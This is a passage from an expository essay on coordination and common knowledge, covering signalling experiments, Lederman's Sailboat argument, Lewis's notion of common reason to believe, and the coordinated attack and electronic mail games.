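Students in the first experiment saw the boxes opened after every trial, so they could learn from one another. They could do this over many trials of other kinds before their first trial with two bananas and one token. Misyak and colleagues removed this feedback in a second experiment, where 16 senders placed tokens on one day, 16 receivers interpreted them on another, and nobody learned how any choice turned out.

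Senders marked the scorpion in 56 per cent of the critical trials. Receivers opened both unmarked boxes 45 per cent of the time and followed the banana code 33 per cent of the time. In the remaining 22 per cent they did something else, such as opening only one unmarked box, possibly to hedge. The reversal therefore appeared without feedback, and about 72 per cent of participants used the scorpion code at least once when it was appropriate.

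Coordination was much weaker, though. If we treat the senders' and receivers' choices as independent, both sides used the scorpion code in about 25 per cent of pairings and the banana code in about 14 per cent. On the illustrative points, they would have done better if everyone had marked a banana and opened the marked box. Many participants could see the better code, but not enough could rely on the other side to see it too. Misyak and colleagues caution that the two experiments differed in several ways, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone.

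Experience can also make a code less flexible. In *The spontaneous creation of systems of conventions* (2017), Misyak and Chater gave different groups different sets of cases early on. Each group favoured a system of signals suited to the cases it had met first, and kept using it for new cases it did not suit. A group's history had become part of its shared basis, even where negotiating afresh might have produced a better code.

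Shared history may even be enough to establish a code without common knowledge. Barr (2004), in *Establishing conventional communication systems*, argues from computer simulations of "egocentric" agents that a community can develop a common set of signals through local interactions between pairs. This could explain how a group settles on a code and keeps it, but it explains less well how players abandon a code on one trial because an axe is missing and return to it on the next.

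### Is there anything to bargain about?

Because both players in this game want the same thing, they have little to negotiate. The code with the highest total payoff also has the highest Nash product, so virtual bargainers and team reasoners would both choose it, and the experiments can't distinguish the two theories. Misyak and colleagues call their players' reasoning "joint inference", a broader term, and Chater allows that players may use "virtual bargaining or some similar mechanism". Chater and colleagues also leave open how much bargaining people simulate on the spot and how much the theory merely gives a rationale for habits people have learned. They take the flexibility of new signals as a reason to think that people improvise a good deal.

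Rational speech act models, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, are a more distinct alternative. They begin with an imaginary literal listener, who takes every signal at its dictionary meaning. A speaker chooses the signal that would best inform this listener, and a more sophisticated listener infers what the speaker must have seen to choose it. For instance, if a friend says that some of the guests have left, you infer that others are still there, because otherwise she would have said "all".

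The simplest version of the model can't produce the reversal, in which the token marks a scorpion instead of a banana. If the token literally means "banana here", no speaker will put it on a scorpion, because that would be false. If it has no literal meaning, the listener learns nothing from it, and further reasoning can't change that.

Later versions allow the listener to be unsure what the signals mean. Suppose he thinks that the token means "banana here" with probability θ and "scorpion here" with probability 1 − θ. When there are two bananas, a speaker who means "scorpion here" can mark only one box, while a speaker who means "banana here" could mark either of two. If the token is on box 1, the listener therefore thinks that the scorpion is

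- in box 1 with probability 1 − θ;
- in box 2 with probability θ/2;
- in box 3 with probability θ/2.

A sender who anticipates this should mark the scorpion if 1 − θ is greater than θ/2, or equivalently if θ is below 2/3. With one banana and two scorpions, by the same reasoning, she should mark the banana if θ is above 1/3. If θ is 0.6, she will switch codes just as the students did, without anyone having to imagine an agreement.

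The same value of θ also works with the wall up. A receiver who thinks one and two bananas equally likely gives the marked box a 0.6 chance of holding a banana and each unmarked box a 0.45 chance. He favours the marked box, so the sender should mark a banana. But the model fails when there is one axe. The receiver now knows that there are two bananas, so the marked box has a 0.6 chance of holding one and each unmarked box has a 0.7 chance. The model therefore predicts that he will open an unmarked box and that the sender will keep marking the scorpion, but most senders switched back to marking a banana.

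Virtual bargaining does better on this point, because two players who would earn the same from either code would presumably agree on the simpler one. Penalizing the indirect code could repair the speech act model, but the model would then depend on the same shared preference for simplicity. The evidence from the one-axe trials is also fairly thin, since receivers in the second experiment were not reliably less likely to use the scorpion code with one axe than with two. The reversal is good evidence that people adjust a signal to what both players can see, but it gives little reason to prefer virtual bargaining to other accounts of how they do this.

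Bundy and Li (2023), in *Representational change is integral to reasoning*, describe a further approach, which treats the reversal as the repair of a faulty theory. Their computer program starts with the receiver's rule written in logic:

mark(*X*, *Y*) ⟹ select(*X*, *Y*)

The program has a rule that if the sender marks box *Y* in game *X*, the receiver selects box *Y*. It also has a list of the selections the rule should and should not produce. A small correction to the rule is enough when there is one banana. When there are two, the rule makes the receiver select the scorpion and miss both bananas, so the program splits it into two rules. The receiver then selects the marked box if there are fewer bananas than scorpions, and every unmarked box if there are fewer scorpions than bananas.

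The repaired rules give the right answer in both games, but they don't include the number of axes, so they would keep the scorpion code even when the receiver can open only one box. A receiver behind the wall couldn't apply them, because he doesn't know which kind of box is more numerous. Two players might also repair their rules differently. Bundy and Li report that their program found 39 ways to repair a different theory, a textbook example about a black swan with only four axioms in the theory. They have developed ways of ranking such repairs, but if a sender and a receiver ranked them differently, each could end up with a sound theory and the receiver could still open the wrong box.

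## Two players looking at the same mast: whether coordination needs common knowledge

With the wall up in the bananas game, one player lacked a fact that the other had. *Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) instead describes two players who see everything they need to see, and each can see the other seeing it. Lederman argues that they still lack common knowledge but can coordinate without it.

The players, Roman and Columba, are ideal reasoners on a game show, and each has a button. They can clearly see each other's faces and the middle of the stage, where the hosts first place a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with one picked at random from boats of various sizes. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both players press, each wins $1,000. Otherwise, a player who presses pays $100, and a player who doesn't press gets nothing. Today the new mast is 300 cm tall.

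They should obviously press. Suppose Roman is sure about the mast and thinks Columba will press with probability *q*. He expects 1,000*q* − 100(1 − *q*) from pressing, which is positive whenever *q* is above 1/11. Hi-Lo has the same threshold, and it also has a second, worse equilibrium like the one here, in which neither player presses because neither would gain by pressing alone.

### Out in the open

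Lederman begins with two friends who stop to look at a street carnival. One of them silently remembers a carnival from her childhood. The carnival is out in the open between them, but the memory is only out in the open once she starts to describe it. Lederman calls what is out in the open "public information" and deliberately leaves the idea undefined.

Most theorists have defined the condition for coordination as common knowledge or something close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates common knowledge with a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. If one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, this becomes common knowledge.

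Few people think that ordinary students reach more than the first few levels. The usual claim is that they could in principle, so ideal reasoners would have common knowledge of whatever was public between them, provided it was also public that they were ideal. Lederman attacks this weaker claim without relying on the familiar objection that a finite mind can't hold infinitely many beliefs. He considers that objection a poor one, because he can easily know that there is not exactly one unicorn, that there are not exactly two, and so on for every number.

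### Twenty steps down the mast

In what follows, "for all Roman knows, the mast is 290 cm tall" means that Roman does not know that it isn't. The argument has three premises:

- *Ideal reasoning.* Each player knows whatever follows logically from the other things he or she knows, at least where it matters to the argument.
- *No known illusion.* If the mast looks *r* cm tall to a player, then for all that player knows, it is *r* cm tall.
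- *Interpersonal ignorance.* If the mast looks *r* cm tall to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks *r* − 10 cm tall to the other.

The hosts have announced that both players are ideal reasoners and have taught them the relevant facts about eyesight, so all three premises are public. The view Lederman is attacking implies that they are also common knowledge.

The 10 cm margin is a round number used for convenience. Lederman uses 3 per cent of the height, because experiments suggest that people comparing objects that differ by about that much pick the taller one roughly 80 per cent of the time. Someone who is right only 80 per cent of the time doesn't *know* which is taller. The exact figure doesn't matter as long as there is some margin and it stays roughly constant over the range.

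Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows, it looks 290 cm tall to Columba. He also knows that she can't tell how tall it looks to him any more precisely than he can tell how tall it looks to her. So if it looks 290 cm tall to her, then for all she knows, it looks 280 cm tall to him. Hence, for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, it looks 280 cm tall to Roman. Each further step adds another "for all he knows" or "for all she knows" and subtracts another 10 cm.

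After twenty steps, the mast looks 100 cm tall to one of the players. By the premise about illusion, it is 100 cm tall for all that player knows, in which case the players would lose money by pressing. If *p* is "the mast is taller than 100 cm", then $E^{21}(p)$ fails, and so does $C(p)$. (At 3 per cent a step, it takes 37 steps to get below 100 cm.) Yet *p* is as public as anything could be, so a fact can be public between ideal reasoners without being common knowledge.

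Roman knows that the mast is taller than 100 cm, knows that Columba knows this, and has many further levels of such knowledge, but not infinitely many. The argument is also compatible with both players knowing their own experiences perfectly. It resembles an earlier argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, but Williamson's implies that people sometimes know things without knowing that they know them. Lederman needs only the modest assumption that Roman can't know exactly how tall the mast looks to Columba.

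Lederman then extends the argument to facts that don't seem to be matters of degree. By varying width, curvature and colour along with height, he reaches a point at which, for all the players commonly know, the boat is a giant piece of canvas on a pole. Similarly, if we vary the pitch and volume of the classroom announcement a little at each step, it isn't common knowledge that anyone uttered words rather than animal noises. Finally, he distorts Roman's appearance until, for all Roman and Columba commonly know, Roman is a rock. Since rocks know nothing, the two have no common knowledge of anything.

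### Breaking a link in the chain

The chain needs every link, so a defender of common knowledge only has to find one that fails. The obvious candidate is interpersonal ignorance. Suppose the hosts own just two boats, with masts of 50 cm and 300 cm, and nobody ever misjudges a mast by more than 30 cm. If all this is common knowledge, a player to whom the mast looks 270 cm tall knows it is the 300 cm mast. She therefore knows that it doesn't look 260 cm tall to the other player. The chain stops at 270 cm, and the players can have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

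Such exceptions could be widespread. Much of what people coordinate on comes in a few distinct kinds, such as which of two doors to use or whose turn it is, rather than varying continuously in size. If small errors are never large enough to make someone mistake one kind for another, they can't add up to a larger one.

Lederman accepts that memory, testimony or another sense can make a premise of the original argument false. But he thinks all of a person's evidence still leaves some small variation in how things appear, and that the chain could use this instead. He would also apply the argument to the way the players learned about the two boats, presumably an announcement. This is much more speculative than the original case. Psychologists have measured how well people compare heights, but nobody has measured the smallest variation that survives everything a person knows, and two ordinary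 people are unlikely to have public information about such a figure. Lederman concedes that his arguments do not show that people never have common knowledge, because the premises about what is public are so demanding. He does establish that being public differs from being common knowledge, since this takes only one clear case and Sailboat looks like one.

There is a quicker argument that common knowledge never occurs. In the standard models, if a fact is common knowledge, then everyone knows that it is. So if Roman has the slightest doubt about whether it is common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, then it isn't, and real people always have some doubt. This argument works only if knowing something means having no doubt. By that standard, Roman hardly knows anything about the mast on his own either, so the argument applies to knowledge in general. Common *p*-belief requires only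 a high probability at each level, so it can survive a small doubt.

### Pressing without common knowledge

*Common knowledge revisited*, a computer science paper, describes a paradox. Common knowledge is supposed to be a prerequisite for coordinated action, yet nobody can attain it in practice. Lederman resolves the paradox by denying that common knowledge is a prerequisite.

Roman needs to know that Columba will press, or at least to think it likely enough. Common knowledge doesn't give him this. As Lederman points out, the players could have common knowledge of the payoffs, the height of the mast and each other's wish to maximise expected winnings, and it would still be consistent for neither to press, so the bad equilibrium remains.

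Lederman thinks Roman knows what Columba will do because he knows what people usually do. For example, when a neighbour at dinner passes the soup, neither person wants it to spill, and people rarely let go without warning. When it is public that some pattern of actions would be best for everyone, people tend to play their part. Columba is in such a situation, so she will probably press.

Lederman shows that this explanation can do without public information. Four levels of shared knowledge could replace it, since people have also tended to play their part whenever everyone knew to four levels that a pattern was best. He finds even this unrealistic, because people seldom work out what others know about what they know. In the version he seems to find most natural, people respond to what they can observe. Two people look at an object, check that the other is looking too, and look back. If it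 is obvious that the object has the feature they need, they go ahead.

The overheard whisper about the gift is evidence against any theory that requires only very few levels of shared knowledge. Lederman suggests that as few as two levels might be enough for people in conversation to settle what a context-dependent expression means. A and B have two levels of shared knowledge about the gift, and that doesn't seem to be enough. The version based on observable behaviour handles the case better, because A and B have never openly attended to the news together and B has little experience of people acting openly on a whisper.

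Common knowledge can even hinder players. In the Centipede game, the argument that nobody pays assumes that each player is sure the other is rational and selfish, and will expect the same of her, through all the remaining turns. If a player doubts this and thinks her partner is more than one-third likely to pay on his next turn, it is worth giving up $1 for that chance of receiving $3. If such doubts keep the game going, both players gain. But these players' interests partly conflict, and they benefit from lacking common knowledge of each other's selfishness. Roman and Columba, by contrast, would lose nothing by having common knowledge of the mast's height.

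A harder question for Lederman is which past cases count as similar. He compares Roman's prediction to the way people manage unfamiliar doorknobs and stove dials, which they usually get right even though nobody can say exactly how. But Roman's success, unlike opening a door, depends on how someone else classifies the situation. If he sees the show as similar to passing the soup, and Columba sees it as similar to a confidence trick, he will press alone and lose $100. They succeed only if she generalises from experience much as he does, even if he never thinks about how she does it. They therefore still need common reasoning, even if they don't need common knowledge.

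### Reasons instead of knowledge

Lewis had already built his theory around such shared ways of drawing conclusions. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) points out that later formal treatments largely dropped this part of it. What Lewis called "common knowledge" in *Convention* consists of *reasons to believe*, so "common reason to believe" describes it better. A person can have reason to believe something without believing it. Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge" because what people have reason to believe may be false.

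His definition starts from some state of affairs *A*. In Sailboat, *A* might be that the boat stands on the stage in plain view of both players, who can also see each other. *A* indicates something to a person if having reason to believe that *A* holds would thereby give her reason to believe it. There is then common reason to believe *p* if *A* holds and

1. everyone has reason to believe that *A* holds;
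2. *A* indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that *A* holds;
3. *A* indicates to everyone that *p*.

Lewis argued that under these conditions everyone has reason to believe *p*, everyone has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe *p*, and so on for every level. He assumed that the parties share their background information and their ways of drawing conclusions. Sugden and the economist Robin Cubitt spelled this assumption out in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), which reconstructs Lewis's theory from the reasoning available to each agent. In their version, a person has reason to believe whatever follows by the rules of reasoning she accepts, whether deductive or inductive.

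Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, compares this reconstruction with Lewis's text and sets out the derivation line by line. Write $R_i(x)$ for "player *i* has reason to believe *x*" and $I_i(x)$ for "*A* indicates *x* to player *i*". Cubitt and Sugden's proof uses three principles:

- *Detachment.* If $R_i(A)$ and $I_i(x)$, then $R_i(x)$. This comes straight from the definition of indication.
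- *Shared standards.* If $I_i(x)$, then $R_i(I_j(x))$. When *A* indicates something to one player, that player has reason to believe that it indicates the same thing to the other.
- *Transfer.* If $I_i(R_j(A))$ and $R_i(I_j(x))$, then $I_i(R_j(x))$. If *A* indicates to Roman that Columba has reason to believe *A*, and he has reason to believe that *A* indicates *x* to her, then *A* indicates to him that she has reason to believe *x*.

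The first three levels then follow. Each of the letters *i*, *j* and *k* can stand for either player.

| Level | Line | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a) $I_i(p)$ | condition 3 |
| 1 | (b) $R_i(p)$ | (a), condition 1, detachment |
| 2 | (c) $R_i(I_j(p))$ | (a), shared standards |
| 2 | (d) $I_i(R_j(p))$ | (c), condition 2, transfer |
| 2 | (e) $R_i(R_j(p))$ | (d), condition 1, detachment |
| 3 | (f) $R_i(I_j(R_k(p)))$ | (d), shared standards |
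| 3 | (g) $I_i(R_j(R_k(p)))$ | (f), condition 2, transfer |
| 3 | (h) $R_i(R_j(R_k(p)))$ | (g), condition 1, detachment |

If *i* and *k* are Roman and *j* is Columba, line (h) means that Roman has reason to believe that Columba has reason to believe that Roman has reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Applying the same three moves to line (g) gives the fourth level, and the process can continue indefinitely.

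Nobody has to reason through all the levels of common knowledge, which Lewis called "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". A person must be rational enough to turn a reason to believe something into an actual belief. Each higher level requires her to be more rational and to have reason to think the others are more rational too. Lewis therefore expected people to form actual beliefs at only the first few levels.

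### A mast measured in feet

Every level above the first relies on shared standards. Suppose the hosts keep the boat behind a curtain and hold up a card that reads "Mast: 10 feet". Both players see the card and see each other reading it, so they have the same evidence. Roman grew up measuring in feet and concludes that the mast is well over 100 cm. Columba doesn't know how long a foot is. The card doesn't indicate to her that the mast is taller than 100 cm, so condition 3 fails and the derivation stops at line (a) for her.

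Now suppose that Columba also knows about feet, but neither player has any reason to think the other does. Both can reach line (b), so each has reason to believe that the mast is tall enough. Neither can reach line (c). Roman, for example, has no reason to believe that the card indicates to Columba what it indicates to him. Without line (c), the players can't reach the second level or any level above it. They have drawn the same conclusion from the same card, but they have no common reason to believe it.

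In a third version, Columba knows nothing about feet, but Roman has good reason to think she does, perhaps because she has an American accent. His side of the derivation holds at every level. He has reason to believe that she has reason to believe that the mast is taller, and so on, but he is wrong about her. If he presses, he will probably be the only one who does. A player can therefore have reasons of this kind at every level and still be mistaken about how the other person thinks.

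So common reasoning is a precondition, because without shared standards, and reason to believe in them, an open fact does not produce common reason to believe anything beyond itself. Chater treats common reasoning as something coordination needs in addition to common knowledge, but on Lewis's theory it comes earlier, because it generates the higher levels of that knowledge. The requirement is also narrower than Chater's wording suggests. Vromen notes that the principle needs to hold only for *p* and for statements about who has reason to believe *p*. Roman and Columba can disagree about politics, and even about what kind of boat it is, as long as both can convert feet into centimetres.

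Pressing does not require it, however. In the second version, suppose each player thinks it 50 per cent likely that the other understands feet and will press if so. Pressing is then worth 500 − 50 = $450 on average, so both should press. They coordinate without a second level because the prize is large compared with the penalty. If the penalty for pressing alone were $2,000, the same player would expect to lose $500, and would need better grounds for thinking that the other reasons as she does.

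The derivation also doesn't show that either player will press the button. It gives them common reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, which doesn't imply anything about pressing. To reach that conclusion, *A* would have to indicate something about behaviour, and Cubitt and Sugden stress that Lewis relied here on inductive reasoning from past cases and on salience, the tendency of some options to stand out. *Common reasoning in games* (Cubitt and Sugden 2014) extended his approach to common knowledge of rationality, modelling the steps by which players reason about a game. But according to Lederman, Lewis was clear that higher-order expectations aren't needed to explain what people do. Lederman and Lewis are much closer on this point than the dispute over common knowledge suggests.

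### The step Lewis did not prove

Lewis's own version of the argument had no separate principles of shared standards and transfer. Its two premises were that *A* indicates to Roman that Columba has reason to believe *A*, and that *A* indicates *p* to Roman. From these Lewis directly concluded that *A* indicates to Roman that Columba has reason to believe *p*. He said this followed if Roman had reason to believe that Columba shared his standards and background information. Vromen finds no proof of this step in the text, and it doesn't follow from Lewis's definition of indication alone, so it has to count as an extra axiom.

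Cubitt and Sugden's two principles together imply the missing step, but Vromen has two objections to how they understand reasons. They require each agent's rules of reasoning to be consistent, so nobody can have reason to believe each of two contradictory things, though people often do. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which was a reason to think him a pacifist, and a Republican, which was a reason to think he wasn't. On their account, everyone also has reason to believe every logical truth, however complicated, which is hard to reconcile with Lewis's idea that a sufficiently rational person comes to believe what she has reason to believe.

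Vromen's repair treats reasons as things that can be combined. If *s* is Roman's reason to believe that *x* implies *y*, and *t* is his reason to believe *x*, then *s* and *t* together form a reason to believe *y*, written *s* · *t*. "*A* indicates *p* to Roman" now means that he has a reason to believe that *A* implies *p*. This captures the word "thereby" in Lewis's definition, because Roman's reason to believe *p* contains his reason to believe *A*. With a weak logic for combining reasons, Vromen can prove the transfer principle instead of assuming it, and his agents don't need reasons to believe every logical truth.

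The repair may also explain why people's actual beliefs stop after a few levels even though each step is logically easy. Each level's reasons are built out of those below it, so the reasons get longer. But Vromen still has to assume shared standards. His proof closes the gap in the reasoning that follows from that assumption, and it doesn't explain how Roman comes to have reason to believe that Columba reads the evidence as he does.

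### Does Lewis's notion survive Sailboat?

Lederman counts Lewis among his targets because Lewis's notion is supposed to become ordinary common knowledge, or at least common belief, when the agents are ideal. Bozdag and Roy (2025) disagree in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*. They accept that Roman and Columba lack ordinary common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, but argue that the players can still have common reason to believe it, and that this makes the height of the mast public.

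Their central point is that a person can have reason to believe something without being able to rule out that it is false. Roman has reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall, but he can't exclude 290 cm. He also has reason to believe that *if* it is 290 cm tall, Columba has reason to believe it is between 280 and 300 cm. To drop the "if", he would need reason to believe that the mast is 290 cm tall, and he has none. The same is true at every later step. So the chain of possibilities reaches 100 cm, as Lederman says, but what the players have reason to believe does not shift to lower heights along the way.

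Bozdag and Roy illustrate this with a model in which each player ranks possible situations by how plausible the evidence makes them. A player *knows* whatever is true in every situation the evidence leaves open, and *has reason to believe* whatever is true in the most plausible of these. Both players rank a situation with a 300 cm mast highest. Links lead from it to situations with masts of 290 and 310 cm, which Roman can't exclude, then to others that Columba couldn't exclude if she were in one of those, and so on. With a margin of 10 cm, twenty links lead to a mast of 100 cm, so there is no common knowledge. But reasons to believe depend only on the highest-ranked situation, which at every level is the one with the 300 cm mast.

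The model proves that the two claims are consistent, which is all Bozdag and Roy say it does. They assume that the scene on the stage meets Lewis's conditions and that the players share standards of reasoning, and don't offer the model as a general theory of reasons.

It also depends on both players finding exactly 300 cm more plausible than any other height. Anyone who looks at a mast from across a stage has reason to believe that it is *about* 300 cm tall. If 290 cm seemed as plausible to Roman as 300 cm, and 280 cm would seem as plausible as 290 cm to someone who saw the mast as 290 cm tall, the chain of inferences would work for reasons to believe as it does for knowledge. Lederman claims that his premises are at least as plausible when "justifiedly believes" replaces "knows" throughout.

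Bozdag and Roy's best answer would be that the scene directly gives the players reason to believe the mast is taller than 100 cm, as Lewis's third condition requires, so they don't have to infer this from an estimate of its exact height. Shared standards of reasoning then give them reason to believe it at the higher levels. That is a good answer, but it relies on Lewis's derivation rather than the model. It also brings the dispute back to interpersonal ignorance. Lederman would ask how Roman can have reason to believe, as firmly at the twentieth level as at the first, that the mast looks tall enough to Columba. Lewis would reply that Roman has the same reason at every level, because the boat is in front of them both and Columba draws conclusions much as he does.

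## Two generals and a message that may be lost: when nearly common knowledge is not enough

Roman and Columba could press their buttons with many levels of shared knowledge about the mast but no common knowledge. In the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978, the standard analysis is that two generals can reach any finite number of levels and still never attack.

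Two generals have camped their divisions on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between. In the version that the economists Morris and Shin use in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996), one general, North, has a reliable report on whether the enemy is prepared. If it is unprepared, the divisions will win by attacking together at dawn. Attacking alone or attacking a prepared enemy would be disastrous. The other general, South, has no report, so he can't attack unless he hears from North. She can reach him only by a messenger, who may get lost in the dark or run into the enemy.

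Suppose the enemy is unprepared and North's first message arrives. South now knows that the enemy is unprepared, but North doesn't know that he knows, and she won't attack unless she is sure that he will too. He therefore sends an acknowledgement. If it arrives, she knows that he knows, but he can't tell whether it arrived, so he waits for her to acknowledge his acknowledgement. If *p* is "the enemy is unprepared", then after *k* deliveries $E^k(p)$ holds and $E^{k+1}(p)$ does not. At the picnic, *k* levels of shared knowledge would have been enough for *k* messy guests, but no finite number of levels is enough for the generals to attack.

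### Why the messages never help

The proof, from Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990), relies on the principle that if a fact is common knowledge, each general knows that it is. So if North has seen and heard exactly the same things on two possible nights, the fact is common knowledge on both nights or on neither. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

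1. Take any night on which *k* messages arrive, and consider the last of them. Say North sent it.
2. She hears nothing afterwards, so for all she can tell, it went astray and nothing else reached South either.
3. Whatever is common knowledge on the actual night would therefore also be common knowledge on that other night, when at most *k* − 1 messages arrive.
4. Apply the same reasoning to the last message of the other night, and continue until no messages are left.

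Anything that is common knowledge after *k* deliveries would therefore have been common knowledge even if no message had been delivered. For example, if the generals share a clock, they can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock without a messenger.

A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. Suppose the generals follow rules that guarantee neither will ever attack alone. Whenever both attack, each knows that both are attacking, because each knows his or her own action and the guarantee covers the other's. Since this is true every night they attack, each also knows that the other knows it, and so on for every level. Without messages there is no attack, so there is no common knowledge of one. By the first result, messages can't create that common knowledge, so generals who insist on the guarantee never attack.

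A messenger who always arrives may still not give the generals common knowledge if his travel time varies. Halpern and Moses imagine two machines, R2 and D2, on a line where a message arrives either at once or after a fixed delay. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another such delay, so they never reach common knowledge. If the machines share a clock and R2 writes the time on the message, they have common knowledge after one delay. Strictly speaking, people can't acquire common knowledge of any new fact either, since no two listeners take in an announcement at exactly the same moment. But Halpern and Moses think few tasks need exact simultaneity. They also note that generals can achieve a high probability of attacking together if they don't require certainty.

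### Generals who follow orders

Suppose that the enemy is unprepared with probability 0.4 and that each message fails with probability 0.1. A joint attack on an unprepared enemy has a value of 1, and any other attack has a value of −2. Headquarters could order North to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and South to attack if he has received at least one message. They would attack together with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and North would attack alone with probability 0.04. The expected value is 0.36 − 0.08 = 0.28, compared with 0.4 if messages never failed. If North also had to wait for a reply, the expected value would fall to about 0.25.

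Morris and Shin show that when messages rarely fail, the first set of orders is the best possible. Coordination with high probability is therefore fairly easy for processors in a computer network, which follow whatever rules their designers choose, but harder for generals who decide for themselves.

Suppose North sends her message and hears nothing back. Either her message failed, which has probability 0.1, or it arrived and the reply failed, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So she should think the probability that her own message failed is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If she follows orders and attacks, her division's expected payoff is 0.47 − 2 × 0.53, or about −0.58. Following orders is still best for the pair, because if South got the message and she stays in camp, he will attack alone. A team reasoner would count South's loss and attack, but a general who cares only about her own division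 would stay.

Virtual bargainers would also have trouble here. They would like to agree on these orders, but if North secretly waits for a reply, her expected payoff rises from 0.28 to 0.32 and South's falls from 0.36 to 0.25. By Misyak and Chater's original test, an agreement that one side can exploit like this isn't feasible.

### The electronic mail game

South can foresee North's temptation and what he will do about it. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned this problem into the electronic mail game, in which North and South sit at computers. If the enemy is unprepared, North's computer automatically sends a message to South's. Each computer then answers every message it receives until a message is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides separately whether to attack.

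The payoffs are as before, except that each player now counts only his or her own. A player who stays in camp gets 0. (Rubinstein's own payoffs also allow an equilibrium in which both players attack whatever happens. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, uses the stricter version followed here, in which attacking a prepared enemy always costs 2.)

Suppose a player who knows that the enemy is unprepared thinks the other player will attack with probability *q*. Attacking is worth *q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 2, which is positive only if *q* is above 2/3. More generally, if a joint attack gains *G* and a lone attack loses *L*, the threshold is *L*/(*L* + *G*).

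The possible outcomes of the exchange begin as follows:

| Messages sent by North, South | Enemy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | prepared | 0.6 |
| 1, 0 | unprepared | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| 1, 1 | unprepared | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.036 |
| 2, 1 | unprepared | 0.4 × 0.9² × 0.1 ≈ 0.032 |
| 2, 2 | unprepared | 0.4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 0.029 |

Each player sees only one of the two counts. North can't distinguish the second row from the third, for example, and South can't distinguish the third from the fourth. If both players are rational, and this is common knowledge, the argument proceeds row by row down the table.

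1. *North has sent nothing.* She knows that the enemy is prepared, so she stays.
2. *South has sent nothing.* He puts 0.6/(0.6 + 0.04), or 0.94, on the enemy being prepared. Even if he were certain that North would attack an unprepared enemy, attacking would lose him about 1.8 on average, so he stays.
3. *North has sent one message.* She puts 0.04/(0.04 + 0.036), or 0.53, on its having failed. If it failed, South has sent nothing and stays, by step 2. The probability that he attacks is therefore at most 0.47. She needs two-thirds, so she stays.
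4. *South has sent one message.* He too puts 0.53 on its having failed. If it failed, North has sent only one message and stays, by step 3. Again 0.47 is too low, so he stays.

The same reasoning applies at every later step. Suppose a player who has sent a given number of messages would stay. The other player, whose next message may have been lost, assigns a probability of more than one half to facing a player in exactly that situation, and so stays too. So neither player ever attacks, however many messages get through.

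A more reliable connection doesn't help. If each message fails with probability ε, a player who hears nothing back assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to his or her last message having failed. This is 0.53 when ε is 0.1 and 0.503 when ε is 0.01, and it never falls below half. When ε is 0.1, a message has a 0.9 chance of arriving, but hearing nothing back lowers the player's estimate to 0.47. Every exchange ends in silence, so both players are always left with this doubt.

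Rubinstein's result therefore depends on the automatic replies being endless. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, whose work Lederman discusses, emphasise that if the number of messages is limited, there are equilibria in which players attack once enough messages have arrived. Suppose South's first reply is the last message anyone can send. He expects no answer, so he learns nothing from silence and still assigns probability 0.9 to his reply having arrived. He can attack, and North can attack if she receives the reply. The result is more robust in other respects. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2000) finds that it still holds with more realistic timing of messages, and in larger groups that meet publicly but never all at once.

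The result also depends on how much a general loses by attacking alone. If the loss were below 0.9 instead of 2, a 0.47 chance that the other general attacks would be enough for North to attack at step 3, and the unravelling would stop. It would also stop there with the payoffs from Hi-Lo or the toy boat game, where the required chance is only 1/11.

### Many levels, or good odds at every level

After seventeen deliveries, the players have seventeen levels of shared knowledge that the enemy is unprepared. This seems close to common knowledge, yet they act as if no message had arrived. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, measured closeness to common knowledge differently. A fact is common *p*-belief, where *p* is now a probability, if all the players are at least *p* confident of it, all are at least *p* confident that they all are, and so on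 without end.

In the electronic mail game, a player needs confidence of at least two-thirds to attack, so that is the relevant *p*. From row "1, 1" downwards, the first message has arrived and both players believe with at least this probability that the enemy is unprepared. In that row, however, North assigns a probability of only 0.47 to South having heard, so the second level of belief holds only from "2, 1" downwards. There South assigns only 0.47 to his reply having arrived, so the third level holds only from "2, 2" downwards. Each level eliminates another row, and no row survives every level. For any *p* up to 0.47, the enemy's unpreparedness becomes common *p*-belief as soon as the first message arrives. The unravelling therefore also stops if a failed attack does so little harm that the confidence needed to attack falls to this range.

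*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* introduces a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can take the risky action if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose the mediator sends each player one message when the enemy is unprepared, and each message fails independently with probability 0.1. A player who receives a message doesn't know whether the other did, so the players lack even the second level of shared knowledge, where each knows that the other knows. But whenever both have received a message, each believes with probability 0.9 that both have. The same 0.9 applies at every higher level, so it is common 0.9-belief that the enemy is unprepared. If both attack on receiving a message, a player who has one expects 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from attacking.

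So the mediator's players can attack because they have one level of knowledge and a high probability at every other level. Rubinstein's players may have seventeen levels of knowledge, but the probability at the eighteenth is below one half, and that doubt undermines the case for attacking at each lower level in turn. Morris and Shin report more generally that, in games with finitely many players and actions, players who could coordinate with common knowledge of the game can very nearly do so with common *p*-belief for some *p* close enough to 1, but not without it. Common *p*-belief makes coordination possible, though staying in camp usually remains an equilibrium too.

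### Small errors about the payoffs

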